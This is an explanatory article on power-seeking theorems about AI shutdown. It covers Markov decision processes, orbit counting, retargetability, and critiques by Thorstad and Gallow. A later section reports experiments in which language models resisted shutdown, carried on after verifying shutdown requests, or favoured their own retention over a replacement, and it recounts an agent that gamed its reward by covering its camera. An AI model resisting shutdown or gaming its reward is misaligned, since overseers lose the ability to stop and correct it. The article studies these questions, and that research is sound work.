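# Why a single shutdown state loses when rewards are drawn at random in power-seeking theorems

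## Markov decision processes, randomly drawn rewards and the shutdown state

Power-seeking theorems are mathematical results about which actions would be best under most of the goals an agent might have. They come from the theory of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act by collecting numerical rewards. In the best-known result, the agent can end up shut down, and the best plan under most goals avoids this.

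The theorems grew out of an informal argument. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, warned that a chess-playing robot would resist anyone who tried to turn it off, unless its builders took special precautions. The robot would do this even without a fear of death, because, as Omohundro explained in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a 2008 talk, a robot that is off plays no more chess. By the robot's own values, any action that lets someone turn it off therefore has very low utility. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reduced the argument to a conditional: if the goal is to play good chess, and being off means playing none, then try to stay on.

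Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, extended the argument beyond chess. In many scenarios, an agent with a goal that extends into the future can make that goal more likely to be achieved if it is still around later to act. It therefore has a reason to preserve itself, even if its designers gave it no final value for its own survival. Bostrom treated this as one case of what he called the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate aims serve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He qualified the claim about survival, writing that the reason applies "to some degree" and that software that can copy itself may have little use for any particular machine.

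Shutdown is ideal for some goals, such as that of a program whose task is to switch itself off, and the informal argument about a wide range of goals gives no way to weigh these against the rest. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) complained that the case so far had been "purely philosophical". They built a model of a universe divided into regions, in which an agent tends to take resources even from regions whose condition does not affect its utility. They did not expect to surprise anyone who already found Omohundro's claim obvious, but they wanted a setting definite enough that people who disagreed could point to the assumption they rejected.

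*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses a simpler model. In the version published in the 2021 NeurIPS proceedings, the model has only states with numerical rewards, and no regions or resources. The paper addresses a dispute between researchers who expected intelligent agents to seek power and others who attributed that expectation to anthropomorphism, the habit of reading human drives into machines. If the tendency followed from the layout of the environment alone, the charge of anthropomorphism would fail, at least for agents that fit the model.

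### States, actions and rewards

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each possible next state for each state and action. These probabilities don't depend on how the agent reached its current state. The theorems allow random transitions, but in the examples below, taking a given action in a given state always leads to the same next state. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state.

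A reward function assigns a number to each state. The agent collects that number at each step it spends in the state, so staying for ten steps yields the number ten times. In this setting, the reward function is the agent's goal, so giving the agent a different goal means changing the numbers and leaving the rest of the MDP the same.

To compare policies one has to add up rewards that arrive at different times. The usual way uses a discount rate, written γ (gamma), a factor between 0 and 1 that multiplies reward once for every step of delay. If the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, its return is

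R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

and a policy is optimal when no other policy has a higher return. With γ at one half, a reward ten steps away counts for about a thousandth of its face value. With γ at 0.99 it still counts for about nine tenths.

As γ approaches 1, the rewards an agent collects along the way matter less relative to those it collects in the long run. In the limit, we can drop the discounting and compare policies by average reward, the mean reward per step over an endless run. An average-optimal policy maximises this mean. A reward collected only once adds nothing to the mean, however large it is, because it is averaged over infinitely many steps. The theorem about shutdown concerns average-optimal policies, so only the places where an agent can remain matter in it.

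The simplest such place is a 1-cycle, a state in which some action leads straight back to the same state. The agent can stay there for ever, and in most 1-cycles it can also leave. An absorbing state, which Turner and colleagues call a terminal state, is a 1-cycle that the agent cannot leave because every action leads back to it. The shutdown state is the absorbing state that represents the agent being switched off. The word "terminal" is slightly misleading because the process continues after the agent arrives, with the agent in the shutdown state at every later step.

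### An environment with eight states

Turner and colleagues illustrate their results with an eight-state MDP. The agent begins in a start state, where it can go left, go right, or enter the shutdown state directly.

Going left takes the agent to L0, the entrance to a pair of states, L1 and L2. The agent can stay in L1 indefinitely. From L2 it can only move back to L1, so it can spend at most every other step in L2. Going right takes it to R0, the entrance to a second pair, R1 and R2, where it can stay in either state or move between them. The agent can never return to Start or cross from one side to the other.

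The right side therefore has every option that the left side has, plus the option of staying in the second state of the pair. Four of the eight states (L1, R1, R2 and shutdown) are 1-cycles, but only shutdown is absorbing, meaning that the agent can never leave it.

### Drawing a reward function at random

Drawing a reward function at random means choosing the eight numbers by chance. Turner and colleagues offer two interpretations. An engineer may know the environment in which a system will run but not the exact reward it will optimise, or someone may want to reason about future agents whose details nobody yet knows. In both cases, the distribution represents the observer's uncertainty and need not describe how people build agents.

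Suppose each reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the draws are 0.41 for Start, 0.93 for L0, 0.35 for L1, 0.80 for L2, 0.62 for shutdown, 0.07 for R0, 0.55 for R1 and 0.48 for R2. The long-run outcomes then compare as follows.

| Long-run outcome | Average reward per step | In this draw |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in L1 | reward of L1 | 0.35 |
| Alternate between L1 and L2 | mean of L1 and L2 | 0.575 |
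| Stay in R1 | reward of R1 | 0.55 |
| Stay in R2 | reward of R2 | 0.48 |
| Alternate between R1 and R2 | mean of R1 and R2 | 0.515 |
| Shutdown | reward of shutdown | 0.62 |

An average-optimal agent with this reward function goes straight into shutdown. The 0.93 at L0 does not tempt it, since it would collect that reward only once, and the 0.80 at L2 loses half its force because the agent must spend every other step in L1. Now exchange the rewards of shutdown and R1. Shutdown is worth 0.55, R1 is worth 0.62, and the same agent goes right and stays there. (Alternating on the right never beats both kinds of staying, whatever the draw, because the mean of two numbers cannot exceed the larger one.)

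The eight rewards in this example are drawn independently from the same distribution, so they are independent and identically distributed (IID). Knowing that R1 has a high reward doesn't help predict R2's reward, and before the draw, every state has the same chance of a high reward.

Exchangeable rewards treat all states equally but need not be independent. Their joint distribution stays the same however the states are relabelled. One way to produce them is to write eight fixed numbers on cards, shuffle the cards and deal one to each state. The rewards then depend on one another, because only one state can receive the highest card, but every state has the same chance of receiving it. Another way is to toss a coin to choose between a high range and a low range, then draw all eight rewards from the chosen range. High rewards then tend to occur together, but no state is more likely than another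 to receive one.

An arbitrary distribution need not respect even that symmetry. It may give R1 and R2 nearly always the same reward while L1's reward varies independently, or give shutdown a higher reward than any other state in nine draws out of ten. In the extreme case, it puts all its probability on a single reward function. Turner and colleagues deliberately include this degenerate case, which is why they hold that their results do not depend on uncertainty about the goal.

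In all these cases, the shutdown state's reward is drawn at random in the same way as every other state's, and an agent in shutdown collects that reward at every step forever. With the first set of rewards above and γ at 0.99, an agent already in shutdown has a return of 0.62 ÷ (1 − 0.99), or 62. Turner and colleagues did not give shutdown a special value chosen by the designer, such as a penalty or the zero that reinforcement learning usually assigns to a finished episode.

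Giving the shutdown state a randomly drawn reward departs from Omohundro's chess robot argument, in which being off is bad because it yields none of what the goal calls for. In the MDP with IID uniform rewards, being off yields one half per step on average, exactly as much as staying in any other single state chosen in advance. If shutdown does worse than the alternatives, it is because there are several of them and the agent can take the best. Turner and colleagues calculate that an agent in the right-hand pair, free to settle in whichever of R1 and R2 has the higher reward, can expect two thirds per step, the average of the larger of two uniform draws.

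### Orbits and the meaning of "most"

There are infinitely many reward functions, so "most reward functions" needs a definition. When rewards are IID, "most" can be defined by probability. Probability alone cannot support a general claim about arbitrary distributions, because a distribution can assign probability 1 to the reward function that gives shutdown a reward of 1 and every other state 0. Turner and colleagues address this by comparing each reward function with the others in its orbit, which is the set of all reward functions obtained by permuting which state gets which reward.

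Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, give a small example from Pac-Man, a video game in which the player eats fruit and pellets in a maze while ghosts chase it. They simplify the game to three final outcomes: a ghost kills Pac-Man at once, Pac-Man survives and ends with a cherry, or it survives and ends with an apple. Death represents shutdown, and the two fruits are live options, meaning long-run outcomes other than shutdown that the agent can still reach. The orbit contains all six ways of assigning the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes.

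| Death by ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | apple |

Death is best in two of the six arrangements and survival in the other four. The same result follows from swapping utilities, without listing all six. When death has the 10, swapping its utility with the cherry's makes the cherry best, and swapping it with the apple's makes the apple best. Each arrangement in which death is best therefore yields two in which survival is best, and no two swaps produce the same arrangement.

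Formally, survival beats death for "most" reward functions if every orbit has at least as many members under which survival is strictly better as members under which death is strictly better. Ties are not counted. An even split satisfies this definition, so it is weaker than the everyday meaning of "most". Turner and Tadepalli therefore add a multiplier n and require at least n times as many members on one side as on the other. In the Pac-Man orbit, n is 2.

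The same counting works in the environment with eight states, though the orbits are larger. Eight different rewards can be arranged in 40,320 ways. If instead one state has reward 1 and the other seven have 0, the orbit has only eight members, one for each place the 1 can go. An average-optimal agent enters shutdown when the 1 is on shutdown. In four other members, the 1 is on L1, L2, R1 or R2 and the agent does better elsewhere, even with L2, where alternating still gives an average reward of one half per step. In the remaining three, the 1 is on Start, L0 or R0 and every long-run outcome gives an average reward of zero, so shutdown ties with the alternatives.

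Turner and colleagues apply the same definition to whole distributions. A distribution's orbit is the set of distributions produced by relabelling the states. If rewards are IID, or more generally exchangeable, relabelling leaves the distribution unchanged, so the orbit has one member and a claim about "most" of it is an ordinary comparison of probabilities. For any other distribution, the claim is about all the relabelled versions taken together, and the distribution someone started from may be in the minority.

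Every member of an orbit counts equally, so in the Pac-Man table the arrangement that assigns 10 to being eaten counts as much as the one that assigns 10 to the apple. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this equal weighting is a choice, and that people may in practice be more likely to specify some members of an orbit than others.

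## The case that the result extends to imperfect and trained agents

By counting the members of each orbit, Turner and colleagues conclude that most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown. This counting result assumes an optimal agent with a randomly drawn reward function, but trained agents make mistakes and engineers choose rewards for a purpose. Two papers argue that the result extends beyond these assumptions. Turner and Tadepalli do not require the agent to be optimal, only that changing its goal can change what it does. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) assumes optimal agents but lets training narrow the goals they could have. It proves that, under some simplifying assumptions, most of the remaining goals still favour avoiding shutdown.

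### Retargetable decision procedures

The swapping argument about the Pac-Man orbit works even if Pac-Man doesn't maximise anything, as long as moving the utilities around moves the choice. Turner and Tadepalli call a procedure with this property retargetable.

To state it exactly, let A be the set containing only death, and B the set containing the cherry and the apple. Write θ for the parameters of the decision procedure, which here are the three utilities, and f(A | θ) for the probability that the procedure ends in A when it has those parameters. The procedure is simply retargetable from A to B if there is a single permutation φ such that, for every θ,

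if f(A | θ) > f(B | θ), then f(B | φ·θ) > f(A | φ·θ),

where φ·θ means the parameters after the permutation. A permutation never turns two different sets of parameters into the same one. Every orbit therefore has at least as many members that favour B as members that favour A.

To show that B wins n times as often, Turner and Tadepalli need n permutations for each orbit, and these must meet three conditions:

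1. Each permutation turns every member of the orbit that favours A into one that favours B.
2. The permuted parameters still belong to Θ, the set of parameters under consideration.
3. Two different permutations never produce the same parameters, even when they start from different members of the orbit.

A procedure that meets these conditions is n-fold retargetable. By Theorem 3.6 of the paper, every orbit then contains at least n times as many members favouring B as favouring A.

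To prove this, suppose m members of an orbit favour A. Each of the n permutations turns them into m different members that favour B (condition 1) and lie in Θ (condition 2). The n resulting groups don't overlap (condition 3), so together they contain n times m members. Leaving out ties, at least n/(n + 1) of the orbit's members therefore favour B.

Small changes to the Pac-Man example show why the last two conditions matter. One change keeps the swap of death and cherry but replaces the swap of death and apple with a rotation that gives death's utility to the cherry, the cherry's to the apple and the apple's to death. When death is best, both permutations make the cherry best, and they lead to the same two arrangements. The proof then establishes only two cases of survival against two of death, although the orbit contains four cases of survival. The other change is to Θ. If nobody would ever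 give the apple the highest utility, Θ contains only the four arrangements in which death or the cherry has the 10. The swap with the apple then leads outside Θ, and death is best in two of the four arrangements and the cherry in the other two.

Many rules besides maximising pass the test. The table gives the probability of death under six rules for the utilities 10, 5 and 0. Each of the three middle columns covers two of the six arrangements.

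| Rule for choosing an outcome | Death worth 10 | Death worth 5 | Death worth 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest utility | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Lowest utility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Probability proportional to e raised to the utility | 0.993 | 0.007 | below 0.001 | 1/3 |
| At random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/3 |
| At random among all outcomes | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
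| Always death | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The averages agree in the first five rows because none of those rules depends on what an outcome is called. Each of the three outcomes therefore receives the same total probability over the whole orbit, however well or badly the rule chooses. Turner and Tadepalli prove a general version for any procedure whose choice depends only on the expected utilities of the options. If B contains n copies of A, and the permutations that match A with its copies leave the full menu of options unchanged, B is favored over A by a factor of at least n in every orbit.

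The random chooser qualifies because it never favours death. It survives two times out of three whatever the utilities, so there is nothing to retarget. A procedure that always ate the cherry would qualify for the same reason. The "stubborn" procedure in the last row fails because it always ends in death, however the utilities are permuted.

This breadth answers the objection that real agents are imperfect, but it also changes what "seek" can mean. The random chooser has no goal and takes no steps to protect itself. It stays alive more often than not because two of the three outcomes involve staying alive. Turner and Tadepalli's title describes retargetable decision-makers as tending to seek power, but for this chooser "seek" can only describe where it ends up.

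### From decision rules to learning algorithms

A real learning system has to discover which outcomes it can bring about. Turner and Tadepalli study this in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has five opening moves, one of which is to climb down a ladder. A simple learning algorithm might try the moves, estimate the reward of each and choose the one with the highest estimate. They show that this algorithm is 4-fold retargetable from the ladder to the other moves, so most ways of assigning rewards to moves lead it away from the ladder.

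Suppose that four of the five opening moves kill the player and only climbing down the ladder is safe. If rewards attach to moves, most reward assignments end in death. If rewards attach instead to what is on the screen a thousand steps later, most assignments lead down the ladder, because many more screens are possible for a living player than for a dead one. The same theorem gives both results, applied first to moves and then to screens. The shutdown conclusion therefore depends on agents having goals about where they end up. Turner and Tadepalli regard an agent that can be retargeted only over moves as less worrying but also less useful.

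Retargetability also depends on how competent the training algorithm is. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm for Atari games, explores too poorly to train an agent that leaves the first room. Changing the rewards for treasure elsewhere doesn't help, because the algorithm never encounters that treasure. Turner and Tadepalli expect Go-Explore, a later algorithm that solved the game, to be much more retargetable. They also speculate that better algorithms are generally more retargetable, since training methods are useful largely because engineers can point them at different tasks. On this view, today's agents fail to resist shutdown partly because they cannot yet learn the long sequences of actions that resistance would require, and more capable training would remove that obstacle.

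The theorem does not go as far as that speculation. It applies to the whole training process, with the reward as input and the agent's behaviour as output, and does not establish that the trained agent pursues the reward. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge in a footnote that reward modifies a network during training without ensuring that the network will pursue reward in new situations. Another problem is that an engineer picks one reward function, usually with care, and a result that holds for most of its permutations is weak evidence about the one chosen. Krakovna and Kramar take up this problem.

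### Goals that fit the training data

Krakovna and Kramar grant that training shapes an agent's goals to reflect its designers' preferences, but they argue that training data leaves much about those goals undetermined. They assume that the agent learns a goal, which they treat as a reward function, and that this function may differ from the one used in training. They define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions for which the agent's action is optimal in every state it visited during training.

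Their example is CoinRun, a game where the agent runs through a level to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so the goals "reach the coin" and "reach the end" led to the same actions and both belong to the set. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

For shutdown, Krakovna and Kramar consider a trained agent in a state it did not visit in training. One action always leads to a shutdown state, which is also new to the agent. Some of the other actions lead to recurrent states, meaning states that the agent has a policy for returning to repeatedly. A 1-cycle is the simplest example. The agent receives the shutdown state's reward only once, unlike in Turner and colleagues' model. This makes shutdown less likely, separately from the effect of the number of alternatives.

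Their Proposition 3 concerns swapping the rewards of the shutdown state and a recurrent state. It uses V, the expected number of visits to the recurrent state, discounted by γ. If γ is 0.9 and the agent can reach the recurrent state in one step and stay there, V is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10. If the reward is 8 for shutdown and 0.5 for the recurrent state, shutting down gives 8 and staying in the recurrent state gives 5, so the agent shuts down. After the swap, shutting down gives 0.5 and staying gives 80.

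The same thing happens whenever V is greater than 1 and the rewards are non-negative. If shutdown was optimal before the swap, its one-time reward was at least V times the recurrent state's reward, so it was the larger of the two (unless both were zero). The swap moves the larger reward to the recurrent state, where it counts V times, and the smaller one to shutdown, so the agent now does better by not shutting down.

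This gives n permutations, one for each reachable recurrent state with V above 1. Each swap changes the agent's choice, which meets condition 1 of Theorem 3.6. Each swap involves only states outside the training data, so Krakovna and Kramar conclude that the new reward function still fits the training data, as condition 2 requires. For condition 3, they note that before any swap the shutdown state has a higher reward than any of the n recurrent states. Each swap moves this high reward to a different recurrent state, so no two swaps can give the same reward function.

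Theorem 3.6 then applies. In every orbit inside the training-compatible set, at least n/(n + 1) of the reward functions that aren't indifferent to shutdown favour avoiding it, where n is the number of suitable recurrent states. The share is at least three quarters with three such states and at least 99 per cent with 99.

### The assumptions and what they carry

Krakovna and Kramar list six simplifying assumptions they would like later work to relax. The last three rows of the table come from the model's setup.

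| Assumption | What it does in the argument |
|---|---|
| Training gives the agent a goal | Supplies something to count |
| The goal is a uniform random draw from the compatible set | Turns a share of goals into a probability |
| There are finitely many states and actions | Keeps each orbit finite |
| Rewards are non-negative | Ensures that the route to a recurrent state costs nothing |
| The discount rate is high enough | Makes repeated visits count for more than one payment |
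| No training state is reachable from the new state | Leaves every reachable recurrent state free for a swap |
| The shutdown state did not occur in training | Leaves its reward free for a swap |
| The agent acts optimally on its goal | Connects the goal to the choice |
| Shutdown works with certainty and pays once | Fixes the return from shutting down |

The condition on discounting is mild. If the agent first reaches a recurrent state on step d and then stays, V equals γ^(d−1)/(1 − γ). For a state one step away, V exceeds 1 at any positive γ. For V to exceed 1 at a state ten steps away, γ must be above roughly 0.82, and at a hundred steps, above roughly 0.97. Lowering γ therefore shrinks n by removing distant states but keeps nearby ones.

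The ban on returning to training states also seems stronger than the proof needs. The swap works for any recurrent state outside the training data, whether or not the agent can return to training states. Without the ban, one could count only the recurrent states outside the training data and accept a smaller n.

Non-negative rewards matter more, because the agent receives the shutdown reward once but the recurrent state's reward at every step, so negative rewards give it a reason to shut down. Suppose again that γ = 0.9, and that the recurrent state has a reward of −1 and shutdown a reward of −2. The discounted total is −10 for staying and −2 for shutting down, so the agent shuts down. If the two rewards are swapped, the totals are −20 and −1, and the agent still shuts down.

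The most important assumption is that reward functions are drawn uniformly. The set contains reward functions with arbitrarily large values, so no uniform distribution over it exists unless the rewards are bounded. Adding a bound is easy, but it is harder to tell whether a learned goal is as likely to place a high reward on an unfamiliar shutdown state as on any unfamiliar recurrent state. Training behaviour that fits both possibilities cannot settle this, but the learning method might, since neural networks generalise in patterned ways. Krakovna and Kramar move the random draw from the engineer's choice of reward to the network's generalisation to unfamiliar states, and their conclusion still depends on that draw not favouring either kind of state.

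The result depends almost as much on shutdown being absent from training. If the agent had visited the shutdown state in training, that state's reward would help to explain the agent's behaviour, and swapping it with another state's reward could produce a reward function that no longer fits. Condition 2 would then fail for some or all of the swaps, so the theorem does not cover an agent trained on shutdown itself.

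The proof also seems to need an unlisted condition. Suppose an action the agent passed over in training leads from a familiar state to one of the unfamiliar recurrent states. Moving a high reward onto that unfamiliar state could make this action better than the one the agent learned to take. If compatibility depends on long-run return, the new reward function would then no longer fit the training behaviour, even though the swap changed no reward the agent had collected. This problem does not arise when familiar states cannot lead to unfamiliar ones. Otherwise, one has to check which swaps keep the reward function inside the compatible set.

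Krakovna and Kramar's theorem is therefore a conditional result about goals that training leaves open. It answers the objection that designers never draw rewards at random, because even good training rewards can leave the reward of an unfamiliar shutdown state undetermined. How often this happens, and how learning then determines that reward, are empirical questions.

### Shutdown experiments on language models

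Some tests of language models have found resistance to shutdown. Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen models a series of maths problems, and the models ran a command to fetch each one. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of the command would shut the model down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reports that three of the models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

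Thorstad reports that telling the models to comply with shutdown requests cut resistance to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance also fell to 2 per cent when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else. Thorstad thinks the other twelve models might well count as evidence against widespread resistance, and cautions against drawing broad conclusions from one harmless task.

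Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, rebuilt the environment to find out why models resist. They ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each set of instructions and counted anything other than immediately running the command as non-compliance. Without advance warning, the model complied 7 per cent of the time. When the instructions said that a shutdown message might come and that the model must allow it, compliance rose to 84 per cent. It reached 100 per cent when the instructions also said that shutdown took precedence over the maths and that the model should keep running the command. Compliance stayed at 100 per cent when the message added that the model would be wiped and replaced by a newer one.

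The clarified instructions also stopped o3 and o4-mini from resisting shutdown, over 500 runs. In a further test, Rajamanoharan and Nanda kept the original instructions but asked for shutdown only after the model had submitted its answers. All three models complied every time. They conclude that the models were trying to finish a task under unclear instructions, though they don't rule out a mild preference for survival. Clarifications written by Palisade Research, which had first reported the behaviour, worked less well than Rajamanoharan and Nanda's.

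In the comments on their post, a reader objected that this explanation concedes the point, because a model that resists shutdown to finish its task is showing the reasoning that worries people about instrumental convergence. A co-author replied that a task set in the prompt is much easier to constrain than a lasting goal acquired in training. Whichever is right about the danger, they are describing the behaviour of Omohundro's chess robot, and that behaviour doesn't depend on shutdown being one state among many.

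Newer experiments give agents clearer requests and more realistic work. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserts a shutdown request into the record of a task in progress and asks the model to respond. The agent can check a digital signature to see whether the request comes from its trusted operator. The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5 and Grok 4.6, on bug fixes, command-line tasks and recorded sessions with software developers, in 63,000 evaluations. Overall non-compliance was 0.8 per cent on the bug fixes, 3.6 per cent on the command-line tasks and 1.4 per cent on the developer sessions. The highest rate for any model was 11.7 per cent, for Qwen 3.8 27B on the command-line tasks.

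Without the signature check, that model's rate rose to 47.5 per cent, and Fable 5's rose from 0 to 23 per cent on the same tasks. Some of this probably reflects reasonable caution about unauthenticated messages, but doubt about authority can't explain all of the resistance, since some agents verified a request and carried on anyway. In the main experiment, agents gave putting the task first as their reason in 12 to 26 per cent of non-compliant responses, depending on the dataset. In all three datasets, agents resisted least when told that their task had been cancelled, as one would expect if unfinished work is part of the cause.

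In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) show a model the test scores of an existing system and a slightly better replacement, and ask whether to upgrade. The model answers once in each system's role. It counts as biased if it recommends keeping the old system when it plays the old system, and installing the new one when it plays the replacement. Most of the 23 models did this in more than 40 per cent of 1,000 scenarios, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 3.5 per cent. The reversal shows that the assigned role affects the recommendation. It is weaker evidence that models prefer to survive, because a model that argues for whichever side it is given would produce the same pattern.

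None of these experiments tests the counting claim. The experimenters set the task, such as solving the problems or fixing the bug, and do not draw rewards at random over a set of outcomes that includes shutdown. They also don't vary the number of alternatives to shutdown. A resistance rate of 95 per cent could arise because shutdown would interrupt the task, and it might be just as high with only one alternative. A rate of zero wouldn't refute the theorems either, because a model that has learned to obey shutdown requests may fall in the minority that the theorems allow, or outside their assumptions.

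The claim makes a numerical prediction. If shutdown and k live options are equally likely to be best, an optimal agent avoids shutdown with probability k/(k + 1), which is one half for one live option, two thirds for two and nine tenths for nine. A good experiment would train many agents on tasks that never involve shutdown, place them in an unfamiliar environment where shutdown is one of the possible outcomes, and then add more outcomes to see whether fewer agents shut down. This would be more informative than giving an agent random scores for each outcome, which would test little beyond its ability to pick the largest.

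## The case that counting reward functions does not predict behaviour

Critics of the power-seeking theorems object to treating the share of reward functions that favour a behaviour as a forecast of what an agent will do. Few dispute the mathematics. Some deny that the goals of real agents resemble a random draw. Others accept that assumption for the sake of argument but conclude that it implies less than people worried about AI tend to claim.

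### An agent's own rewards and their permutations

An agent acts on the rewards it has, not on the rewards it would have had under some permutation. Thorstad (2026) makes this point in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* with the eight-state environment described earlier. The first row of the table gives the agent's values in his example. Each of the other rows swaps the value of shutdown with that of one other state.

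| | Shutdown | Start | L0 | Left pair | R0 | Right pair | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's values | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2, 2 | 0 | 1, 1 | shut down |
| Swap with a state on the right | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2, 2 | 0 | 1, 3 | go right |
| Swap with a state on the left | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3, 2 | 0 | 1, 1 | go left |

In the last row, shutdown loses whichever left-hand state has the 3. If it is L1, the agent can stay there for 3 per step. If it is L2, alternating gives 2.5, which is more than the 2 from shutdown.

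The orbit contains 1,680 different arrangements of these eight values. For an average-optimal agent, some live option beats shutdown in 1,210 of them, while shutdown ties for best in 149 and is strictly best in 321. An agent with the values in the first row still shuts down. What it would do under a permutation of those values is, in Thorstad's phrase, "motivationally inert".

Counting reward functions does not predict behaviour even if the agent is unsure of its own rewards. Thorstad (2024) argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that the agent's decision already takes its uncertainty into account. If the agent gives the first row a probability of nine tenths and the second row one tenth, it expects 2.8 per step from shutdown, 2 from the left side and at most 1.2 from the right, so it shuts down. The remaining 1,678 arrangements do not affect this choice because the agent gives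 them zero probability.

Defenders of the theorems can accept all of this, because the count is meant for an observer who doesn't know the agent's values. For that observer, the count matters only if the agent might really have had the other reward functions in the orbit. Thorstad examines this condition next.

### Which values could easily have arisen

He thinks the most natural reading of the theorem is that an agent that favours shutdown does so by luck. On this reading, a slightly different design or training environment could easily have given the agent a permuted version of its values, and most of those versions would lead it to avoid shutdown. If developers train many such agents, they should expect many of them to resist shutdown.

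Thorstad notes that we cannot confirm this from the model, because it does not include training or the learning of values. He also gives a clear counterexample. He can help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a person who thinks robbing her is mildly good and helping her is terrible. Some people may be like that, but it is implausible that Thorstad could easily have become one, even with different parents and a different upbringing.

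Adding crimes doesn't change this. If he could also blackmail or murder her, 18 of the 24 ways to assign four different values to the four acts would put the highest value on a crime. With 99 possible crimes, the share would be 99 per cent. Yet listing more possible crimes doesn't make anyone more likely to harm an old lady. The example therefore challenges a central feature of the counting result, that the probability of avoiding shutdown, k/(k + 1), rises with every live option.

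One reply is that Thorstad's robbery example relies on what we know about people. Parents, schools and laws all deal with robbery, so we have good evidence about most people's values on the subject. We may have no such evidence about an AI system in a situation unlike any in its training, which is why Krakovna and Kramar confine their theorem to goals that training leaves open. But not knowing how an agent values an unfamiliar state is different from knowing that all the possibilities are equally likely. The reply therefore limits where Thorstad's example applies, but does not establish that counting reward functions predicts behaviour.

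The example also makes every alternative to the good act a serious crime. Thorstad says that his conclusion about shutdown holds "particularly" when the other outcomes involve grievous harm to humanity, and that a superintelligent agent with imperfect moral learning could reliably see that shutting down was better. But nothing in the eight-state environment makes staying in R1 harmful. For a coding agent, the alternatives to shutdown might be finishing a bug fix, running more tests or beginning the next task. Learning that murder is wrong gives the agent no reason to rank shutdown above any of these. It would have to learn the narrower lesson that carrying on against an operator's instructions is objectionable, which training may or may not teach.

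### Equal weights and the choices of designers

Turner and colleagues foresaw part of this criticism. They acknowledge that equal weighting is a choice and that designers try to specify good rewards.

Modest departures from equal weighting can remove the majority. In the Pac-Man orbit, survival is best in four arrangements and death in two. If designers are twice as likely to specify each of those two as each of the other four, survival and death are equally likely to be best. If they are eighteen times as likely, death is best nine times out of ten. In general, with k live options and no ties, the majority disappears once each arrangement in which shutdown is best is k times as likely as each of the others.

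Turner and colleagues reply that reward functions without bad incentives may still be hard to specify. Thorstad himself mentions a real example, in which an agent that was supposed to water tomatoes was rewarded for reducing the number of visibly dry ones. It put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. He answers that such failures come from simple systems with crude, hard-coded goals. When he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, it refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research and gave sensible moral reasons.

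A refusal in conversation is good evidence that a model understands the problem, but weaker evidence of what it would do during a task. In experiments by Biyani and colleagues, some agents checked that a shutdown request was genuine and carried on anyway. So giving a system the right goals is still difficult, even when the system can describe them.

The tomato agent is no better as evidence for equal weighting, though. Its reward was close to what the designers wanted and failed at a particular point, where the number of dry tomatoes differed from the number the agent could see. Mistakes of this kind cluster around the intended goal and how it is measured. They give us reason to expect some bad incentives, but no reason to expect them in the proportions found in an orbit. Thorstad similarly argues that theorems that assume almost nothing about designers can show at most that designers should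 use some judgment.

Turner returned to trained systems in the 2022 paper with Tadepalli. In a passage they label as speculation, they suggest that a highly capable agent may come to pursue goals it represents internally, and that different reward settings would train different goals into it. They compare this to altering a person's reward circuitry, which would presumably change their priorities. If this is right, they expect advanced reinforcement learning to produce policies that tend to seek power "for most settings of the reward function".

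In 2022, Turner thought the theorems could bear on trained policies, but only through a link between reward and internal goals that the theorems don't supply. Thorstad objects that this conjecture goes well beyond the formal results and needs its own detailed argument.

### What follows if desires are random

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that rewards are drawn at random, and uses decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, to work out the consequences. He first distinguishes what would be useful to an agent from what it would be rational for the agent to pursue. For example, being a billionaire would help him with many of his aims, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money.

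His model concerns a superintelligent agent called Sia, about whose desires we know nothing. Sia gives a number to each way the whole world might turn out and chooses the act with the highest expected value. These possible worlds include Sia's own choice, so two different acts never lead to the same world. Gallow calls Sia's desires randomly sampled if they meet three conditions:

1. We expect every world to satisfy Sia's desires to the same degree.
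2. For each world, values above and below that expectation are equally likely.
3. Learning how much Sia values some worlds tells us nothing about how much it values others.

IID uniform rewards satisfy all three.

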